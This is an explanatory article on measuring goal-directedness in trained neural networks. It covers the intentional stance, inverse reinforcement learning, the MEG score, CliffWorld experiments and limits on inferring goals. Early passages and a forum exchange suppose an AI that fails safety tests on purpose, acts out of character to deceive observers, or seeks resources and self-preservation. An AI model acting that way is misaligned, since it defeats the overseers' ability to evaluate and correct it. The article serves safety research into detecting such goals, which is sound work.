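# Empirical tests for goal-directedness in trained neural networks

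## What it means for a trained network to pursue a goal

Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system organises its behaviour around bringing about some outcome. Biologists and philosophers have argued about it since at least the 1940s, mostly with animals, thermostats and homing torpedoes in mind. More recently, artificial intelligence researchers have applied the idea to neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network does well at some task. Because nobody writes a goal into the network by hand, researchers have to test whether it pursues one and, if so, which.

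*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) uses a version of the stock example, in which a mouse starts in the middle of a small grid, sees a piece of cheese to its left or right, and moves. If the mouse goes to the cheese on whichever side it appears, most people would say that it wants the cheese. But an observer who has only watched runs with the cheese on the right can't tell whether the mouse wants cheese or has a habit of turning right. A cautious observer might say only that the mouse behaves this way because it was trained with cheese as the reward. That is true in either case, since the same training could teach the mouse to seek cheese or to turn right.

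The difference matters for AI safety because a system that competently pursues the wrong goal is a bigger problem than one that has only learned to turn right and is useless in a new maze. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) warn in *Discovering Agents* that a system which competently pursues a goal may become dangerous outside the conditions its designers anticipated, and may seek resources or its own preservation as a means to that goal. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that a system with the wrong goal could also behave well, or fail a safety test on purpose, when doing so serves the goal.

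### From the mouse to the network

A network's policy corresponds to the mouse's way of choosing. It gives the probability π(a | s) of each action a in each state s. Researchers usually model the surroundings as a Markov decision process (MDP), in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. Arghal and colleagues use a typical MDP, a grid in which the states are the squares and the actions are up, down, left and right. Each action moves the agent one square unless a wall is in the way.

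An MDP also has a reward function, which assigns a number to states or outcomes, and a discount factor γ, usually between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less. An optimal policy maximizes the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t. When researchers use a reward function as a hypothesis about what goal a system pursues, they often call it a utility function.

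In reinforcement learning, a network acts, and the training algorithm adjusts its weights to make actions that led to more reward more probable. An agent is "model-free" if its designers gave it neither a model of its environment nor a planning algorithm, and it learns from reward alone. Developers normally freeze the weights after training. The reward function is part of the training set-up, and the finished network doesn't necessarily contain a copy of it.

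Researchers can also study a network's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing an input. A probe is a small classifier trained to read one piece of information from these numbers, such as the square where the cheese lies. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. To test whether it does, researchers change activations during a run and check whether behaviour changes as predicted. They may copy in activations from another run (patching), remove some (ablation) or push them in a chosen direction (steering). Arghal and colleagues cite the well-known case of a network trained to predict moves in the board game Othello. The network held a representation of the board, and that representation was causally relevant to its predictions.

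Some of this work looks for forethought, which can mean a plan, look-ahead or search. A plan is a sequence of future actions that the network represents before taking them. For example, the activations of a network that moves a mouse through a maze might encode "left, left, up" before the mouse moves. Look-ahead is the internal use of information about future moves along at least one line of play, as when the first step depends on what lies three steps further on. Search is a stronger property because it requires comparing several candidate sequences by their predicted outcomes, such as a corridor that ends in a wall and one that ends in cheese. A network that follows a single line without comparing it with others has look-ahead but not search.

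A system can pursue a goal in the broad sense without any of these. A bacterium, for example, can climb a sugar gradient without a plan. Model-free agents can still have them, since there is evidence that model-free agents that play Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, plan internally.

### A goal as whatever best predicts behaviour

Most behavioural tests start from an account by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. The physical stance uses the thing's material make-up and the laws of physics. The design stance ignores the materials and assumes that the thing will work as designed, which is how people know when an alarm clock will ring. The intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent. It attributes to the thing the beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world, and the desires it ought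 to have, then predicts that it will act to further those desires in the light of those beliefs. For example, someone taking this stance might predict that a chess computer will decline to take a knight because it knows that the capture would eventually lose it a rook.

Dennett holds that any system whose behavior the intentional stance predicts reliably and in many circumstances really is a believer, "whatever its innards" (*Precis of the intentional stance*, 1988). He considers attribution objective because the predictions succeed or fail, but he thinks only someone who adopts the stance can see what there is to attribute.

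Dennett's account appeals to people studying large networks because it requires no understanding of the weights. It is also very permissive. Dennett applies it to clams and thermostats, and even to lightning, which an electrician described to him as wanting to find the best way to ground. A usable test has to measure how much attributing a goal helps. MacDermott and colleagues use a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which scores how much better than chance one can predict a policy's actions by assuming that it optimises a given utility function. They also have to restrict the permitted goals, because any behaviour maximises some utility function, however peculiar.

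Goals are also harder to infer from actions in language models than in animals. With animals, an observer can usually assume the desires (food, safety, mating) and infer the beliefs from the actions. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that with a language model both are often uncertain, so many combinations of belief and goal fit the same action. For example, a mouse that walks away from cheese may not want it, or may think it is in the other direction.

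### A goal as what behaviour adapts to preserve

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. To show why it is not enough to look at what a system actually does, they use the example of a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock is optimal for stopping the water, but it would not change if the pipe were wider.

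In one worked example, a mouse on ice stands in the middle of three squares and chooses left or right. It moves the way it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese lies on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. Choosing right therefore gets the cheese 70 per cent of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), and choosing left gets it 30 per cent of the time.

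If the cheese is on the right only one time in ten, and the mouse has enough trials to learn this, a mouse that seeks cheese will switch to choosing left and still get the cheese 70 per cent of the time. A mouse with a habit of choosing right will continue to do so, and its success rate will drop to 30 per cent. A mouse that likes the right-hand square will also keep choosing right, so moving the cheese does not distinguish it from the mouse with the habit. Changing the ice does. If the mouse now slips three times out of four, the one that likes the right-hand square should start choosing left, while the one with the habit will still choose right. The goals an experiment can distinguish therefore depend on what the experimenter changes.

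Kenton and colleagues' definition is awkward for trained networks because it counts the process of reinforcement learning as an agent but not, in general, the frozen policy it produces. Similarly, they do not count a thermostat as an agent, because it does not adapt when somebody rewires the heater to cool the room. They do count the thermostat together with its designers, who would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring.

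Experiments on frozen networks thus test something weaker than the definition requires, which is whether the policy already responds well to changes it can observe. For example, a frozen policy that takes the cheese's position as input can turn left when the cheese is on the left. Language models are a less clear case because, as Kenton and colleagues observe, one can tell a human in words that actions now have different consequences, and one can also tell a language model whose weights are frozen.

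The definition is also hard to apply to a physical system. In a comment on zac_kenton's forum post *Discovering Agents* (2022), which summarizes the paper, Ryan Carey objected that one must already know which parts of the system count as its policy and which count as representations of its influence on the world. He asked whether a spinal reflex, for example, counts as a policy. Tom Everitt, a coauthor of the paper, answered that a reflex inherits its agency from evolution, as a thermostat does from its designers. He distinguished such cases from "proper agents", such as humans, which can adapt to a new environment without evolving again. His reply clarifies the concept but leaves much of Carey's practical problem unsolved.

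In work from biology, Lee and McShea's *Operationalizing Goal Directedness* (2020) measures by degree two long-recognised marks of goal-directed behaviour, persistence and plasticity. Persistence is the tendency to return to a course towards the goal after a disturbance, as when a homing torpedo is distracted by whales and resumes its course once they have passed. They measure it by how much more likely than chance the system is to move towards the goal. Plasticity is the ability to find the goal from different starting points, and they measure it by how much more the route lengthens with distance from the goal than a perfectly direct route would.

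Lee and McShea applied both measures to bacteria swimming up a chemical gradient and to a person following a gradient of heat. They concluded that goal-directedness comes in degrees and has at least two partly independent components. The experimenter has to name the goal beforehand, because the measures do not identify it. Lee and McShea also set no threshold above which a system counts as goal-directed.

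### A goal as something inside the system

A ball in a bowl also returns to the bottom after every push. Few people would call it goal-directed, and cases like it have long led philosophers to look to internal mechanisms. Lee and McShea trace this approach to Rosenblueth and colleagues, who argued in 1943 that goal-directed behaviour requires negative feedback, in which signals from the goal correct the course. An early objection was that people can pursue goals that send no signals, as when they searched for the Holy Grail.

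Recent work looks for an internal representation of the goal. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) contrasts Dennett with the philosopher Jerry Fodor, for whom beliefs and desires are real internal states that cause actions. On Fodor's view, two systems could behave identically even though only one has the goal. The paper also draws on a requirement from earlier work on rational agents: an agent should keep a goal active while pursuing it and drop it on achieving it or finding it impossible. Researchers can therefore check when a goal is active, not only whether the word "cheese" is present in the activations. The forum post *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* likewise defines the internal notion by how an agent represents and uses a goal.

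Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that a system's goal is always represented inside it. A mouse might reliably reach cheese while representing only "something yellow", in which case part of what makes cheese its goal lies outside its head. Different systems, or even one system, may also implement the same goal in different ways. To illustrate this, they trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks. A classifier trained to tell from the raw weights which task a network had learned did no better than chance. This result is a reason not to expect one signature of a goal across many networks, but it is weak evidence about probes that read the activations of a single network, where the representation only has to be consistent within that network.

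AI safety researchers had the same disagreement on the online forums where they first took up the word. In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, Rohin Shah treated an agent that searches over actions for the best one as intuitively goal-directed, but noted an exception for an agent that selects actions beginning with the letter A. Adam Shimi argued for a definition based on behaviour alone. Richard Ngo favoured a list of internal abilities and traits, which Kenton and colleagues give as self-awareness, planning, consequentialism, scale, coherence and flexibility.

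Shimi later called his earlier argument confused and thanked Ngo for thought-provoking comments. In *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux* he still held that what people care about is a range of behaviours, but granted that checking for them probably requires knowledge of a system's structure, since there may be no other tractable way to find out what the system will do. A reader asked about a system that temporarily acts out of character in order to deceive. Shimi replied that the system must eventually act on its goal to achieve it, but admitted that he was not sure anyone could detect the deception. A safety test that waits for the system to act on its goal may detect it too late, which is the strongest practical reason to examine the system's internal structure.

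### Ability, training and instructions

Whichever notion of goal pursuit a researcher adopts, an agent's failure to reach a goal is poor evidence that it lacks the goal. A mouse with no sense of smell may miss cheese that it would otherwise have pursued, and Arghal and colleagues make the same point about agents that consistently fail a task. Success can also mislead. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine replacing the cheese with a black hole that the mouse ends up in whichever way it moves, so the outcome doesn't show whether the mouse was pursuing it or wandering at random.

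The training reward does not determine an agent's goal either. If the cheese was always on the right during training, seeking cheese and turning right earned the same reward. In a new environment, the agent may then stay competent while pursuing something other than what its designers rewarded, a failure that researchers call goal misgeneralisation.

A language model agent's goal can depend on the instruction it receives. An agent that fetches cheese when told to fetch cheese, and olives when told to fetch olives, looks inconsistent to an observer who considers only the food. MacDermott and colleagues recommend including the instruction among the variables a candidate goal can depend on, so that experimenters can test whether the agent's goal is to fetch whatever the instruction names. How specifically to describe a goal is still partly the experimenter's choice. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether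 a mouse is after this piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and testing each possibility requires a different experiment.

| Family of test | What researchers observe | What they infer | Access they need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting a reward function to behaviour | The actions a policy chooses across many situations | Which candidate goal best predicts the actions, and how well | Records of behaviour, plus a model of the environment or the ability to run other policies in it |
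| Changing the situation | Whether behaviour still leads to the same outcome after a change in layout, obstacles or the effects of actions | Which outcome the behaviour tracks, and across which changes | Control of the environment and the ability to rerun the network |
| Looking inside the network | Activations, and behaviour after researchers alter them | Whether the network represents a goal or plan, or carries out a search, and whether this drives its actions | The network's weights and activations, with the ability to change activations during a run |

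## Scoring behaviour by how well a reward function predicts it

Ordinary reinforcement learning produces a policy from a reward function, while inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) uses an agent's observed behaviour to infer the reward function it appears to optimise. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave early algorithms for IRL in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They hoped IRL would let machines learn skills from experts and let scientists find out what reward a natural system is optimising.

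Ng and Russell assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal, but many reward functions fit the same behaviour. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits a mouse that runs towards the cheese or away from it. They therefore chose a reward function that favours the observed policy over the alternatives by as much as possible. This rules out the zero reward but doesn't guarantee that the chosen function matches the agent's goal. As Gleave and Toyer (2022) explain in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, some of the remaining differences between reward functions are harmless. Doubling every reward, for example, never changes which policy is best. Other differences change the best policy, though perhaps only in situations where nobody has observed the agent.

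### Allowing for mistakes

Optimality is a poor assumption for people, who often make mistakes, and for trained networks, which rarely learn a task perfectly. An approach that avoids this assumption began with *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004), which treats the reward as a weighted sum of known features. For a driver, these might be speed, distance from other cars and time spent off the road. A learner that matches the expert's average total for each feature also earns the same average reward, whatever the weights are. However, many different policies can match the totals, and usually none of them is exactly optimal for any weights.

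Brian Ziebart and his coauthors modelled the routes that drivers take in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008). They proposed choosing the most random behaviour that matches the observed features, which adds the fewest assumptions to the data. They measured randomness by entropy, the average of −log p, where p is the probability of what actually happens. The most random behaviour also gives every action some probability, so one wrong turn does not refute the hypothesis that a driver wants to get home.

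This works less well when the environment is random too. Suppose a mouse can cross either solid floor or ice, where it may slip. Entropy computed over whole journeys counts the randomness of the slipping as well as that of the mouse's choices. A model that maximises this entropy therefore gives extra probability to crossing the ice, and predicts a preference for risk that the mouse may not have. *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) instead uses causal entropy, which counts only the uncertainty about each action given what has happened so far. In the resulting model, an action's probability rises exponentially with its value, so mistakes are rarer the more value they lose.

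Ziebart and colleagues also proved that the maximum causal entropy policy minimises the worst-case expected log loss over all true behaviours consistent with the observed features. Log loss is a penalty of −log p for each action, where p is the probability the policy assigned to that action.

They tested the method on a simulated helicopter, using five deliberately imperfect demonstrations of hovering, each 100 steps long. An older method performed poorly because no controller optimal for any cost function matched the demonstrations. A controller optimised for the costs the new method inferred always did at least as well on the true costs as the demonstrations, and often did better.

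By 2022 maximum causal entropy had become the most popular form of IRL, according to Gleave and Toyer, and it had scaled to simulated robots with continuous movements. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) extends it to models of very large populations of agents. The main alternative is Bayesian IRL, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007). It returns a probability distribution over reward functions rather than a single one, so it shows when several could explain the same behaviour, but it is harder to scale.

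### Agents and devices

An inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) algorithm assumes that a system has a goal and infers which one, so it returns a reward function for any behaviour, even that of a stone. A test of goal-directedness can't make this assumption, because it has to determine whether the system has a goal at all.

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two ways of predicting a system's behaviour. A "device" is a rule that maps inputs directly to outputs, while an "agent" is a utility function plus the assumption that the system more or less optimises it. A falling stone is easier to predict as a device, because a goal of reaching the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, since the two descriptions are about equally simple. Orseau and colleagues also discuss the policy network of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program,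 which plays well even without search. The network only reacts to the board, but "it wants to win" is a far shorter description than its weights.

To turn this into a number, they gave agents and devices equal prior probability and applied Bayes' rule:

P(agent | behaviour) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device)

Here M_agent is the average probability of the observed actions under the agent hypotheses, and M_device is the same average under the device hypotheses.

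The test environment was a grid with walls and four coloured balloons, in which a triangle moved up, down, left or right. A device's move depended only on the kind of square in front of it and its last move. It was a table with one move for each of the 24 possible situations, plus some chance of deviating. An agent had one of the four balloons as its goal and usually took a best move towards it, with an unknown error rate. The experimenters chose the triangle's moves themselves, so this tested the measure, not a trained network.

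The table gives the negative log-likelihood of each run under the two kinds of hypothesis. A lower number means a better prediction.

| What the triangle did | Device | Agent | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
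| Turned whenever it faced a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Headed for one balloon, then switched to another | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device (probability 0.92) |

The direct run to the magenta balloon favours the agent hypothesis by 6.85 nats, or odds of more than 900 to 1. The roundabout route to the blue balloon also counts as agent behaviour, because that balloon would be hard to reach using a simple table of reactions.

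Several verdicts depend on which hypotheses the observer allows. In the run that switched balloons, the agent hypotheses included agents that occasionally change their minds. Without these, the agent score was 92.14 and the device explanation scored better. The only goals on the list were balloons, so the observer could not consider that the triangle that turned at walls might have wanted to avoid them. The random run fitted neither explanation well, and was classed as a device only because the method has no third option.

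Orseau and colleagues considered a more principled version in which the hypotheses are all possible computer programs, with shorter ones more probable. But a device program can imitate any agent by including a planner, which adds a fixed amount to the program's length. The evidence for agency can never exceed that amount. Penalising slow programs reduces this problem, but the penalty doesn't count the planning done by the agent hypotheses, so everything may start to look like an agent. They suggested compensating with a heavier penalty on complicated goals. They call the final probability subjective, which seems right given how many such choices go into it.

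### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues compare the goal hypothesis with pure chance, which removes the need to list devices. Their measure, MEG, starts with a candidate utility function U. For every level of expected utility that some policy could achieve, they find the most random policy that achieves exactly that level. This gives a family of model agents that all pursue U with different degrees of competence, so a clumsy agent can still count as goal-directed. MEG is the score of whichever model agent best predicts the real policy π, minus the score of a uniform guess:

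MEG(π) = max over π′ of E[ Σₜ ( log π′(aₜ | sₜ) − log(1/n) ) ]

Here π′ ranges over the family of model agents, n is the number of available actions, and the expectation is over the situations and actions that the real policy produces.

In an MDP, the model agents are the soft-optimal policies, which favour actions of higher value without always taking the best one:

π_β(a | s) = exp(β·Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β·Q(s, b))

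The rationality parameter β sets how strongly the policy favours better actions. At β = 0 it is random, and as β grows it approaches an optimal policy. A negative β describes an agent that tries to get as little utility as possible. Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s, assuming that the agent will continue to act in the same soft-optimal way:

Q(s, a) = E[ u + (1/β)·log Σ_b exp(β·Q(s′, b)) ]

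where u is the immediate utility and s′ is the next state. At the last step only the expected immediate utility remains, so a computer can start there and work backwards.

Each attainable level of utility corresponds to one value of β, so finding the best model agent only requires finding the best β. The algorithm starts with a trial β, computes the soft-optimal policy, and compares its expected utility with that of the real policy. It raises β if the real policy's expected utility is higher, lowers β if it is lower, and repeats until the two match. This leads to the best β because the difference between the two utilities equals the slope of predictive accuracy as β changes, and accuracy has a single peak. For a perfectly optimal policy, the best β is infinite, so the algorithm approaches the correct score without reaching it.

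### A mouse that usually goes to the cheese

Suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves towards it with probability 0.8. The candidate utility function gives +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it, so the mouse's expected utility is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

At β = 0 the model mouse moves at random and earns 0 on average. The real mouse earns more, so β has to rise. At β = 1 the model mouse earns about 0.76, which is too much. The two match at β = log 2, or about 0.69, where the model mouse goes to the cheese with probability

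e^β / (e^β + e^−β) = 2 / (2 + 0.5) = 0.8

The average log-probability that this model gives to the real mouse's moves is 0.8·log 0.8 + 0.2·log 0.2 = −0.50. A coin flip gives log 0.5 = −0.69. MEG is the difference, −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. If the mouse always went to the cheese, the best model would predict every move with certainty, so its average log-probability would be 0 and MEG would be 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69.

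Fitting β also keeps the score from depending on the scale of the utilities. Putting the utility function directly into Ziebart's model gives the perfect mouse's moves an average log-probability of −0.13. Doubling the utilities, so that getting the cheese is worth +2 and missing it −2, raises this to −0.018, and the mouse looks more goal-directed even though its behaviour and goal are the same. With MEG, doubling the utilities halves the best β and leaves the score unchanged.

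### When nobody knows the goal

Observers often have only a suspicion about a system's goal. For example, MacDermott and colleagues describe a content recommender that may be trying to influence its users' preferences in some unknown direction. In such cases, they choose the variables that the goal might concern, consider a class of utility functions over those variables, and report the highest MEG of any function in the class.

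For the mouse, the only relevant variable is whether it gets the cheese, so the observer needs to consider only a preference for cheese, a preference against it, and indifference. For larger problems, the observer represents the utility function as a neural network and adjusts its weights together with β. The rule, which is similar to the one for β, raises the utility of situations that the real policy reaches more often than the model agent does, and lowers the utility of those that the real policy reaches less often. This search can get stuck on a mediocre utility function, so the result is only a lower bound on the true score.

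### Properties of the score

Multiplying the utility function by a nonzero number or adding a constant to it does not change MEG. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that a utility function is unique up to a shift and a positive rescaling, but MEG also ignores the sign. A mouse that avoids the cheese with probability 0.8 therefore scores 0.19 for the goal of getting it, with β = −log 2. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that MEG measures how unlikely a policy's performance is to be accidental, and that consistent failure is as unlikely to be accidental as consistent success. They add that one can give the score a minus sign when the policy does worse than chance. That seems worth doing for safety purposes, because a system that pursues an outcome calls for a very different response from one that prevents it.

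The score is never below zero, and a random policy scores zero. The maximum is the natural logarithm of the number of options, summed over all decisions. A policy scores the maximum if it is the only optimal policy or the only worst one. If several policies are optimal, behaving like one of them is weaker evidence. The maximum is 0.69 for one choice between two moves but about 13.9 for ten choices among four, so raw scores from different environments are hard to compare.

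A system that cannot affect a utility function always has a MEG of zero with respect to it. All policies then earn the same utility, so the most random policy that earns that amount is uniform and predicts behaviour no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard object that in a grid without cheese every behaviour is equally goal-directed towards cheese, since zero is also the highest score available. This is true, but it is not a problem for MEG, because a score of zero means that the goal does not help predict behaviour. The same reply applies to their example of a mouse that falls into a black hole whichever way it moves, provided that the utility depends only on falling in.

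The last property concerns goals that serve other goals. Suppose a mouse's moves today affect its weight next week only through whether it gets the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues prove that the mouse must then score at least as high for the cheese as for its weight. This result, which they call the pseudo-terminal goals theorem, applies whenever decisions affect the final outcome only through some intermediate variables.

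The proof constructs a new utility function that assigns each value of the intermediate variables the average utility of the outcomes that follow it. Every policy then has the same expected utility under both functions, so any prediction based on the distant goal can also be made from the nearer one. Testers therefore don't have to follow a system arbitrarily far into the future to find signs of a distant goal. For the same reason, they can't use MEG to determine whether the mouse wants the cheese for its own sake.

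### The CliffWorld experiments

MacDermott and colleagues tried both versions of MEG in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 rows and 10 columns. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right corner without stepping on the cliff that runs along the top row between them. With probability 0.3, wind pushes it one square further up than it intended. The reward is +10 for reaching the goal, −10 for a cliff square and −1 for any other square. For the unknown-utility version, a neural network with one hidden layer of 256 units represented the utility of each state.

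In one experiment, the agent's policy was made progressively more random by raising a parameter ε from 0.1 to 0.9. The table shows some of the scores.

| ε | MEG for the environment's reward | MEG with unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.091 |

Both scores fall almost to zero, as they should, since no goal predicts a random policy better than chance. The low starting point in the middle column is more surprising. In the other experiment, the optimal policy for the ordinary one-square goal scored 37.8 for the environment's reward, so a little randomness seems to have removed most of the score. This is probably because a soft-optimal agent makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones, whereas this policy is as likely to err beside the cliff as anywhere else. Its low reward then lowers β,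 so the model predicts frequent mistakes everywhere. If so, an agent can have the goal and still score low because its mistakes differ from those the model predicts.

The other experiment made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to as many as four, and measured the optimal policy each time.

| Squares in the goal | MEG for the true reward | MEG with unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
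| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the true reward falls by about half, though it rises slightly at the last step. When a goal is easy, many policies do well at it, so doing well is weaker evidence that the agent is pursuing that goal. The unknown-utility score stays high because the optimal policy always heads for the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts the policy's path better than the true reward does.

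This makes it hard to identify a system's goal. The policy was optimal for a four-square goal, but the goal that best predicted its behaviour was narrower, and these runs don't show whether the agent would also accept the other squares. The table also confirms that the search gives only a lower bound. With a one-square goal, the unknown-utility score should be at least 37.8 if the network can represent the environment's reward, but the search averaged 34.3.

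### Limits and objections

MacDermott and colleagues ran their experiments, which they describe as small-scale, on a laptop. To compute MEG, a researcher must be able to run various policies in the environment, so a log of past behaviour is not enough. They also expect the computation may be intractable for large problems, which would include measuring most of the networks people worry about.

The score depends on which variables the researcher chooses. If a utility function may depend on the actions themselves, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because some utility function rewards exactly what it does. Measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would therefore be uninformative. But if the researcher leaves out the variable that the system's goal concerns, the score may be misleadingly low. Recording an outcome as yes or no rather than in fine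 detail can also change the score. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that MEG measures the evidence of goal-directedness that a set of variables provides, and that a lack of such evidence does not show that a system lacks goals.

MEG also depends on the situations that a policy encounters. Suppose two mice have policies that differ only at the first junction, where one turns into a maze and the other into an empty corridor. Either mouse would always head for the cheese in the maze and wander about in the corridor, but each encounters only one of them, so their scores can differ by any amount.

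Kenton and colleagues' definition, which asks how a system would adapt to changes in its environment, handles such cases better, but it requires the modeller to label certain variables as mechanisms. In the mouse example, their algorithm finds an agent only when the model has those labels, while MEG gives the same answer with or without them. "Measuring Goal-Directedness" suggests computing MEG under deliberate changes to the environment, which might separate true goals from ones that merely correlate with them, but leaves this to future work.

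Rajcic and Søgaard also point out that MEG models one agent in an environment that does not react strategically. If two mice compete for the cheese, each one's best move depends on the other's, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This is a serious problem for people or networks that are still learning, but less so for frozen networks, because a researcher can run them and treat all but the one being tested as part of the environment. Ziebart and colleagues had already shown that inferring one agent's utility reduces to the ordinary single-agent problem once the other agents' policies are known.

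Rajcic and Søgaard conclude from difficulties like these that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, and that a score only describes how well a system fits a particular formal model. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats formal measures of this kind as the answer to the same worry, since they make the interpretation explicit and relative to stated candidate goals. The two positions are closer than they sound, because researchers who fix the same utility functions, variables and environment should all compute the same MEG. They can still disagree about what to fix, so readers learn very little from a safety team's score unless the team also reports these choices.

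MEG also does not distinguish a lack of ability from a lack of interest. Tom Everitt, one of its designers, addressed this in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) with a different measure that compares an agent's performance with what its capabilities would allow.

### Related measures

In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) sought a measure that is easier to compute. They generate some policies at random and others by inventing a random reward function and solving for a near-optimal policy. They define a policy as goal-directed to the extent that the second procedure is more likely than the first to produce it. To avoid calculating these probabilities, they train a classifier to guess which procedure a policy came from.

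The test used 10,000 random MDPs with 10 states and 4 actions each. The most useful feature was whether the policy stayed where it was, followed by how many states it went on to visit. Policies that kept moving and reached more states looked more goal-directed. This agrees with earlier theory about optimal policies, but it also suggests that the classifier may partly be detecting how much a policy moves.

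Xu and Rivera then fine-tuned copies of a language model, Llama-2-7B, on maths problems. They trained some copies using the error on only one random token (a word or piece of a word) per example, and others using the error on every token. They regard one-token training as similar to a sparse reward, which gives reward in only a few states and so favours policies that look far ahead. A classifier trained on the models' activations could still tell the two kinds apart when the models had trained on a different set of maths problems, and it placed models trained on ten tokens per example in between. This is evidence that the training method leaves a detectable trace in a model's activations, but it is weak evidence about goals, because nobody showed independently that the one-token models pursued goals any more than the others did.

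Newer proposals use different measures. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) defines an "intention quotient", which measures how close a policy comes to the best possible one for achieving a stated aim from a given state. It also considers the gap between the best and worst possible policies, because when that gap is small, the agent's choices hardly matter and so reveal little about its intentions. *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments* (2026) looks for the reward function that would produce the same behaviour as the objective under study, puts it in a standard form, and measures its distance from the reward function of a perfectly agentic objective.

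These measures still need someone to name an aim or an ideal to compare with. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), a mathematical treatment of Dennett's idea that uses only external behaviour, notes that the same system can generally be interpreted as an agent in many ways. MacDermott and colleagues hope to narrow the choice by applying MEG to utility functions that take a network's hidden states as input, so that the candidate goals can concern what happens inside the network as well as what it does.

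## Why behaviour alone does not settle which goal an agent has

MEG and similar measures score the goals that a researcher thinks to test. Identifying an agent's actual goal is harder. Several theoretical results show limits on what an observer can infer about it from behaviour, even with unlimited data. How severe these limits are depends on what the observer already knows about the agent.

### A goal that fits any behaviour

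Take any deterministic policy π and define a reward function that pays 1 for the action π takes in each state and 0 for every other action:

R_π(s, a) = 1 if a = π(s), and 0 otherwise

For any policy, one can define a reward function that rewards exactly the actions the policy takes, and the policy maximises it perfectly. By this standard, a mouse with a habit of turning right has the goal of turning right, and a clock has the goal of moving its hands exactly as it does. An observer learns nothing about a policy from this construction, because it works for every policy.

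MacDermott and colleagues describe two remedies and adopt the one that excludes actions from the variables a goal can concern. Suppose the cheese is equally often on the left and on the right, and the mouse always turns right. If the utility function can depend on the move itself, the mouse's MEG is 0.69, the maximum. If it can depend only on whether the mouse gets the cheese, the MEG is zero, because the mouse gets the cheese half the time, as a random mouse would. This remedy works less well when the outcome reveals the action. If the utility function can depend on which square the mouse ends up in, one that favours the right-hand square predicts the mouse's moves as well as R_π does.

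The other remedy is to penalise complicated utility functions. "Get the cheese" is short, while R_π usually has to contain the whole policy, so the penalty favours "get the cheese" as the goal of a mouse that finds cheese in a hundred different mazes. The penalty doesn't help much against simple habits, since "turn right" is also short. It also depends on the observer knowing how the mouse turns its goals into actions.

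### Five mice that behave identically

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They divide an agent into a reward function R and a "planner" p, the procedure that turns the reward into a policy, including all the agent's biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R) = π. For any policy π and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce π.

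The table applies this to a mouse that always goes to the cheese, whether it is on the left or the right.

| Mouse | What it wants | How it chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | The cheese | Takes the best action for its goal |
| Anti-rational | To avoid the cheese | Takes the worst action for its goal |
| Confused | The empty side | Tries to take the best action, but mistakes left for right |
| Indifferent | Nothing | Follows a fixed rule that happens to lead to the cheese |
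| Literal | To make whatever move its policy makes | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |

Watching the mice in more mazes might not reveal their goals. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every possible state, so there is nothing left to observe. The anti-rational mouse wants to avoid the cheese but goes to it in every maze because it gets every decision exactly wrong.

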